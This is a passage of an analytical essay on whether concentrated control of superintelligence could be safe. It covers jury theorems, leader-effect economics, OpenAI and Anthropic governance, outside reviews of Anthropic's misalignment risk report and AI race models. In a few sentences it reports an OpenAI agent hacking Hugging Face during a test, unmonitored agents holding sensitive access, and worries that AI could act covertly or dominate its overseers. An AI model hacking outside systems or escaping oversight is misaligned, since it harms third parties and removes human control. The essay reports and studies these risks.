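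### Honest mistakes

Well-intentioned people also make mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem is an old argument for involving more people in a decision. It concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each of three people is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and larger groups do better.

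But people who listen to the same experts and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If all their errors are the same, a thousand deciders are no better than one. The table also includes a case in between, where everyone relies on one shared source in half of all decisions and judges independently in the other half. The shared source is right 60% of the time.

| Number of deciders | Errors independent | Errors shared half the time | Errors always shared |
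|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 60% |

In the intermediate case, no group of any size can do better than 80%. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such theorems as the technical core of the argument that democracies make better decisions. The mathematics can also count against democracy. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people will be right about 2% of the time.

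Competence also matters a great deal. A majority vote of five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of 60 people who are each right 60% of the time. Defenders of a small, careful group can fairly cite this result, but they would have to show that its members think independently. Close colleagues who have worked from the same assumptions for years probably don't. A middle power could add most by bringing different information and assumptions, because copying Washington's analysis would add a vote without improving accuracy much.

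In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to doubt central decisions. An economy relies heavily on local knowledge, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is unreliable, and no planner could gather it all. Prices let people use this knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

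A superintelligence could gather and process far more information than any planning ministry, and if honest, it would not lie to its ruler as the Soviet party chief did. That weakens Hayek's argument, perhaps a lot. But people may have reasons to hide what they know from a ruler, and they often find out what they want only when they have to choose and pay for it. A sensible ruler could leave most such choices to markets and local governments. So Hayek's argument is stronger against central management of everyday life than against a central authority that makes only a few large decisions. For those decisions, the ability to notice and correct mistakes matters most.

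### Disagreement about what is good

The jury theorem applies only if one option is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out. People who disagree about what makes a life or a society good may not agree on what would count as a correct answer.

Forethought's essay assumes that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of what is achievable. If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, a global dictator with good advisers might well find that range, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought so. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would produce such agreement. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue particular ideals much further, those ideals may diverge, just as two people who start in the same place will be close together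 after each walks ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advice might not help, because politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out.

The essay is more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a flourishing society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Philosophers call this kind of bargain moral trade. It also works on a small scale. Someone who cares about litter might start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering.

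Bargaining of this kind requires each side to control something the other wants, and a sole ruler has no need to bargain. A view that nobody in the ruling group holds may also disappear from the discussion. If 1% of people hold a view that turns out to be right, a ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of sharing it. A random group of ten has just under a 10% chance of including at least one person who holds it, and a group of 500 has over a 99% chance, though real ruling groups are less varied than random ones.

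A serious weakness of compromise is that people can also bargain with threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care pay. On some moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. A single ruler could stop this, which may be the best argument for central control where values are concerned. The essay leaves open whether a legal system could reliably prevent threats and still be acceptable to everyone. Compromise probably needs an authority strong enough to enforce some rules, but that authority would not also have to choose everyone's goals.

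Someone who expects values never to converge might decide to seek power personally. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. That person would still hold only a ten-millionth of the world's power, so the future would improve very little by their standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people could do more good in other ways. But they make an exception for anyone who can multiply their power enormously, so their argument would do little to restrain the head of a leading AI company.

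### If the ruler really is good

If a "good" ruler is one who will always want what is best for everyone, the worries about corruption and selection disappear, but nobody could check in advance that a ruler fits this definition. Cotton-Barratt accepts that some people might remain benevolent with absolute power, but adds that it is hard to tell who they are. Succession is still a problem unless the ruler hands power back in time, and even good rulers would always have a reason to delay, because keeping control would preserve their options.

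Good people can still make mistakes. One risk Herd lists is that a basically good ruler makes a huge moral error, such as failing to see that some AI systems have interests of their own, and never corrects it. Disagreement about values also remains a problem unless the ruler happens to have the right values, and people with other values would dispute that the ruler does.

Pettit's argument applies in full to well-intentioned rulers, since it was about kind masters from the start. Of these arguments, it is the hardest to answer by pointing to the ruler's character. It may also be the easiest to outweigh, because it gives no reason to expect that anyone will suffer. The argument from error does, so it is the stronger practical reason not to rely on a ruler's good intentions.

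### If the ruler is an AI with good values

Some people would rather trust AI systems to decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, while acknowledging deep uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people, with the systems deciding what makes sense to reward. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, discusses this suggestion in *All Watched Over* (2026) and thinks such an "AI parent" looks rather close to a benevolent dictator.

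An AI would not grow old, and it might have no desire for luxury or status. Cotton-Barratt allows that it might not need social pressure to keep it decent if people had good reason to believe that its values would last, but he doubts that they could be confident of this. The problem of selection would shift to the people who choose the AI's values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's values coerce its users, the main coercer is whoever set those values. A few employees of one company could then be making the world's decisions through the AI. The problem of succession would also return whenever a new model replaced the old one.

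An AI might be right far more often than any human, but copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so a vote among a million of them could be little more reliable than the opinion of one. Governments that all take advice from the same few models would also start to make the same mistakes.

Domination could be harder to fix under an AI than under a human ruler. Republicans normally respond to a dominating institution by reforming it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that reform does not work when an AI dominates because it is much more capable than its overseers. Central banks make many decisions without asking voters, but legislators understand enough to change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence, by contrast, would mean little if nobody could use it in practice.

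Non-domination does not rule out all delegation. In an example from Pettit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Similarly, an AI that people could really instruct and overrule would not dominate them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and companies, with checks and balances among all four.

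The drawback of such checks is that some vetoes will make things worse if an AI's judgement really is better than people's. Barak would accept that. He wants developers to train good behaviour into models, but does not think a model's good personality can ever substitute for democracy. The better people can verify an AI's values, the weaker the safety argument for a veto becomes. Until they can verify those values, people need a legal right to say no, enough understanding of the AI's decisions to contest them, and the ability to run essential services without it.

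## What does experience show about good intentions without checks?

Nobody has ruled with the help of a superintelligence, so evidence about unchecked good intentions has to come from related cases. Economists have measured how much a single national leader can change, and psychologists have given volunteers power over one another. Two of the leading AI companies also began with a promise to put humanity ahead of profit, and both now have a track record.

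### How much one leader matters

Comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because growth also affects who stays in power. Voters are more likely to support governments during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths doesn't usually depend on the economy. For 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, they compared the country's growth in the five years before with its growth in the five years after.

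Changes in growth around these leaders' deaths had 31% more variance than would be expected if leaders didn't matter. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so by Jones and Olken's formula, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes growth by 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats, the excess variance was 62%, which gives about 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, but there were only 22 of them, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

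Over 20 years, an extra 2.1 points of growth a year would leave a country whose autocrat was one standard deviation better than average about 50% richer than it would have been under an average one. An autocrat one standard deviation worse than average would leave it about a third poorer. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. China's growth averaged 1.7% under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

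Those cases are dramatic, but across all 57 deaths the average change in growth was almost exactly zero. Growth changed more, for better or worse, when the leader was an autocrat, especially one with no legislature or political parties to deal with. One result favours Herd, who argued that secure rulers would become kinder. If power steadily corrupted people, growth should have recovered most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest, but time in office did not predict the change in growth. Growth is a crude measure of a ruler's character, though, and 57 cases are not many.

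A country that wanted a good autocrat would have difficulty choosing one, because it is hard to tell how much a leader contributes to growth. In *Leader value added*, Easterly and Pennings (2025) estimated each leader's contribution with a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores. They found statistically significant effects for only a few leaders, and many of those were surprises. Average growth during a leader's time in office, which is the basis of most leaders' reputations, was largely useless as a measure of their contribution.

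They also found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to have a significant effect than leaders of democracies. This seems to conflict with Jones and Olken, though both results could be right if growth in autocracies is noisier, which would make individual effects harder to detect. Either way, economists struggle to identify good autocrats even in hindsight and with decades of data, whereas anyone choosing who should control a superintelligence would have to judge the candidates in advance.

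### Democracy, growth and famine

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. They studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after a recession, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. To account for this, they compared countries with similar recent growth. In a separate test, they used regional waves of democratisation, assuming that a neighbour's revolution affects a country's politics but not, by itself, its economy.

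That is about 0.7% a year, a third of the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in an autocrat's quality. A country with an unusually good autocrat could therefore do better than a typical democracy, at least until he died. The theory about neighbours is also debatable, because a revolution next door can disrupt trade. The gains seem to come partly through schooling, investment and less unrest, so the study is weak evidence of how well democracy stops a leader from making a terrible decision.

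In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Rulers don't go hungry themselves, but in a democracy they can lose elections for letting others starve, and they can learn what is happening from a free press. Sen's main example of what happens without these checks is China's famine of 1958–61, which killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and at the worst point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. China's leaders had not set out to starve anyone, but their plan was disastrous and nobody could safely tell them so.

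Critics have looked for exceptions to Sen's claim. *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (Rubin, 2009) examines food crises under elected governments in Bihar, India (1966–67), Malawi (2002) and Niger (2005). Sen's defenders can reply that these crises were too small to count as famines, or that the democracies were not functioning properly. But the second reply would make the claim true by definition if it were applied to every failure.

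A weaker version of Sen's claim has better support. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compared Indian states over more than 30 years. When harvests failed, state governments distributed more food and relief where more people read newspapers and elections were more competitive. All these states belonged to one democracy, so differences between political systems cannot explain the result.

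Newspapers and elections seem to work best against sudden, visible disasters and rather badly against slow ones, a limit Sen himself pointed out. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million more people died in India each year than would have died at China's lower ordinary death rate. Every eight years, those extra deaths added up to as many as China had lost in the famine.

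### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tried to test whether power changes people, and several famous results have not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) used the archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh.

Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, asked some volunteers to remember having power and others to remember being powerless, then asked everyone to draw an E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about an eighth of the second. The psychologists concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. But the study had only 57 volunteers,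 and the difference practically disappeared when Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at 20 universities and online for *Many Labs 3*.

Experiments with real money are more convincing. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let leaders decide how to divide payments between themselves and their followers. Some options paid the leader more but left the group as a whole worse off. Leaders chose these more often when they had more followers and more options. People who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. In *Leader Power and Self-Serving Behavior* (2012), Rus and colleagues found that powerful leaders favoured themselves less when they had to account for their decisions.

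These were short games for small sums, and they need replicating too. They suggest that people take more when they can and less when someone is watching, but give much less support to Cotton-Barratt's stronger claim that power gradually changes what people want.

### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory so that a need for profit would not distort its research. In its 2018 charter, it said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first.

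OpenAI then needed money for chips, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment, with returns for the earliest investors capped at 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board controlled this company and had no legal duty to maximise profits. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

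The board may have been wrong to remove Altman. A law firm that later investigated found that the board had acted within its powers but that his conduct had not required his removal. The employees were also a check of a kind, though they had a large financial interest in the outcome. The episode still shows that a legal right to dismiss someone gives a board little control if the staff, the money and the computers can all leave with him.

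Two state attorneys general kept in place a control over OpenAI that the company had been ready to drop. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its non-profit would give up control. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and corporations in their states, examined the plan. OpenAI dropped that part of it in May 2025. Under the restructuring completed that October, the non-profit owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding on safety. But the caps on investors' returns are gone, and mostly the same people sit on the boards of the non-profit and the company.

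Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who also owns a rival AI company, took OpenAI to court. He had put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact. According to Tom's Hardware, the verdict removed the most prominent legal threat to OpenAI's restructuring. As Fortune (2026) noted, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure, so the case left open whether anyone can enforce a founding promise to humanity.

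### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried to build the public interest into its ownership. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit, but they do not have to answer to the public. In 2023 Anthropic therefore introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Their special shares let them elect some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they would start with one director out of five and work up to three. When the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that their appointees now held a majority on the seven-member board.

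The trustees are only partly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others.

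When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a single new share, held jointly, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The trustees still elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven remain involved for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share is voted the way public shareholders vote.

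According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the supervoting power was meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. That is a sensible aim for a company that might one day need to delay a profitable model, but it also means trusting seven founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, the trustees could be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Its original members included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre. In October 2026, its members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and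 a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant.

The trustees have never publicly fought the founders over anything important, so nobody knows who would win. Pressure can also come from sources other than votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and that several of its suppliers were among the buyers. One of them, Broadcom, bought about $1 billion of stock. It also supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for that equipment.

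### Promises under competition

Both companies have weakened promises that would have been expensive to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Since April 2025 its safety policy has allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google, which never made itself answerable to a charity or a trust, dropped a pledge in 2025 not to develop AI for weapons.

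Anthropic's change was probably the most significant. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone, arguing that stopping while competitors continued would not make the world safer, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the share filing, where Anthropic says it would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. In his reading, Anthropic is also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

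Every developer can argue that if it stops alone, a less careful company might take the lead. This argument is reasonable, but a developer can make it no matter how dangerous its next model is.

Companies sometimes accept delays. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after finding significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). X-Risk Daily reported that eleven days later OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. By then one of its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. GPT-6 Astra was out by the end of September, so the delay cannot have been long.

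### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's new reports gave outsiders claims to check. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It reasoned that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it was wrong.

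Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

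METR (2026) had also found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that this risk had been low in July. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

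Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish. Mowshowitz also points out, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself, such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. This makes the result more informative, because a developer that takes safety seriously and was fairly open about its failures still thought its case was stronger than outside reviewers did. The reviewers could also be mistaken, since they used only Anthropic's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions.

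### From states and companies to AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are a tiny sample, and not a random one. They are worth studying because they reached the frontier, which took enormous sums of money. A laboratory that refused to compromise might have stayed too small for anyone to notice. If so, the leading companies will tend to be those that compromised on their promises, whatever their founders were like.

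The evidence from states comes from more cases, but dictators differ from anyone who might control a superintelligence. Mao depended on millions of officials, who misled him but also limited what he could do. Honest, obedient AI systems might not mislead a ruler, but they might not limit one either. China and Mozambique recovered only after their rulers died, and Herd's ruler might stay in power for centuries.

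OpenAI and Anthropic both needed billions of dollars and feared losing to rivals. Good people in that position could have made most of the same choices without becoming greedy or cruel. If bad incentives rather than bad motives did the damage, replacing the leaders would change little, while outside checks with legal force, like those of the two attorneys general, could change more.

But this explanation also strengthens the case for a single developer with no rivals. The more the broken promises are due to competition, the less obvious it is that another frontier developer in Europe, Japan or Canada would make anyone safer.

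## Does having more actors make AI development safer?

Giving more countries power over AI could make a disaster less likely if they can block one another, or more likely if each can act alone.

Suppose several governments are deciding whether to release a model that is far too dangerous. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. If two governments must both consent, the model is released only if both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If any of five governments can release the model alone, it stays unreleased only if all five are right, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The chance of release is then about 23%.

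Vetoes also block good actions. If each government has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe and useful model, requiring two governments to consent blocks the model nearly 10% of the time, and requiring five to consent blocks it 23% of the time. A majority vote among the five would err only about 0.1% of the time in either direction, but the losing side would have to accept the result.

As with the jury theorem, these figures change if governments make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same advice in half of all cases, the risk with two vetoes rises from 0.25% to 2.6%, while the risk when any of five can act alone falls from 23% to 14%. A second veto, like an extra vote, therefore helps most when the government holding it judges independently.

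### The unilateralist's curse

The case where anyone can act alone is called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, and the whole world gets cooler. A real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

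Even if no actor is selfish or reckless, adding actors makes it more likely that one of them will do something harmful. If n actors each independently have a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Well-meaning actors can correct for this by voting, or by treating everyone else's restraint as evidence that they are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

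One objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour such people. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. For AI, the objection seems right about some actions and wrong about others. An employee who exposes a company's false safety claims does limited harm if mistaken, but a company that publishes the parameters of a dangerous model can't take them back, and a long record of harmless releases is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

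Frontier AI developers can mostly act alone. Anthropic does not need Google's consent to train a more capable model, and neither company needs Japan's. A voluntary pause, by contrast, needs every leading developer to take part, because any one of them can spoil it by carrying on.

### Why rivals cut corners

The curse affects even actors who all want the same thing. Rivals have a further reason to take risks, because they want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this.

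Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

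Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

If n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, so it loses ε/n on average. Teams cut safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = µ/(en), or choose complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

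Adding teams increases the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Enmity increases the risk by making defeat worse. A higher µ reduces the risk because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The table applies the model's formulas to µ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
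|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

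In the version of the model where everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over second place. A Canadian or Japanese project in fifth place would therefore add nothing to the risk, but it could add a great deal if it caught up with the leader.

The surprising result that knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, which would be an argument against inspections, depends on the model's assumptions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck plays a part, so the country with the best score doesn't always win. Countries that learn they are far apart then compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads nearly always decide the race.

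Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once, whereas real companies can watch one another and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Getting ahead of safety research exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits. They race if that danger is small and can hold back out of self-interest alone if it is large enough. In between, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its progress can build a large lead before its rival responds. This setup seems more realistic than a single choice for companies that release new models every few months, and its result on secrecy supports inspections.

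*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which even two companies are certain to race to disaster if trust between them is low.

In most of the more recent models, adding competitors makes AI development more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 53% with two companies and rises to 81% with four or five. The 75% figure is an illustration taken from a forecasting group's scenario, so the changes are more informative than the levels. In the model, each company gets the full advantage of arriving early but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

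In this model, the number of companies matters less than whether they are all bound by the same rule. If one of the three slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only partly and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule makes all three slow to that pace, the risk falls to 6%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce risk but does not slow the race.

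Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published their discoveries at once, since nobody could then get ahead. But publication would also put dangerous discoveries in many more hands, increasing the risk described by the unilateralist's curse. Gan's model leaves out misuse and foreign rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents another model, which divides a fixed pool of resources among companies. As the number of companies grows, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AI to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. The exception, which matters for middle powers, is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could provide a safer route to advanced AI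 and also make private companies more careful (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Competition can either speed up or delay the release of AI products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may release dangerous products too early in order to be first, or may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

All these results rest on assumptions about what companies want, which experiments with people can partly test. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a racing game that more than 300 volunteers played in pairs. Unsafe moves brought faster progress and more money each round, but increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more when they were behind, but this effect was weaker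 and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Neither of the preregistered predictions held up, so these later findings need a new experiment to confirm them. If they hold, a middle power that started a frontier project late would be under particular pressure to take safety risks.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game with AI models as the players, in which raising the number of competitors from three to five had no consistent effect. Some of the models could not keep track of the game properly, so the result is weak evidence about anything except those models.

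### What stronger middle powers would add

Racing is only one way countries affect one another. A May 2026 post from Forethought lists reasons for and against strengthening middle powers, especially democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Its author, who lives in Britain and admits being biased, calls the list a brainstorm and doesn't weigh one side against the other.

The main benefit of having more actors is that the world would not have a single point of failure. If the United States dominated everyone and its political system broke down, the whole world would suffer. Strong middle powers would also mean more strong democracies, and the author thinks many of them look more robust than the American one. These countries would have reasons to want the United States to stay democratic, because a democratic America would probably be a better ally. They would also want several American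 AI companies competing for their business. They could try out different laws and institutions, and press Washington and Beijing to slow down reckless development. The author also expects countries that have to bargain to appeal to shared moral standards, which might make their agreements more ethical.

Having more actors only provides insurance if the others can survive one country's failure. If Europe's armies and hospitals ran entirely on American AI, Europe would still have a single point of failure despite its many governments. Experiments are also less useful when countries have to buy the same few models and accept the same restrictions on their use.

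Having more actors also carries risks. The post lists a greater risk of war and more pressure to race, including pressure to hand power to AI systems that don't share human goals. Weapons that favour the attacker are also harder to control when more countries are powerful. An engineered virus may be much easier to release than to stop, so every additional government able to make one adds to the danger, as in the example with five governments. Finally, persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously might make it arrive sooner. The post doesn't explain how, but governments that take it seriously might well start funding its development.

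War is the hardest of these risks to separate from the benefits. The post suggests that allies might one day demand the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. This would give them a real veto, but a misunderstanding could then start a war between nuclear powers.

Most of the other items divide more clearly into benefits, which come largely from countries being able to refuse something or do things differently at home, and harms, which come largely from countries being able to endanger everyone else. Forethought advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI, but its reason is that catching up would be very hard, not that developing it would be unsafe.

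### One Western project or several

If more developers mean more racing, it might be better to merge existing ones. Some proposals would create a single project for all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what this would change.

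A merger of Western AI companies would end racing between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also end useful competition, in which companies publish safety research to look responsible and examine one another's systems for faults. Regulation might reduce racing without a merger.

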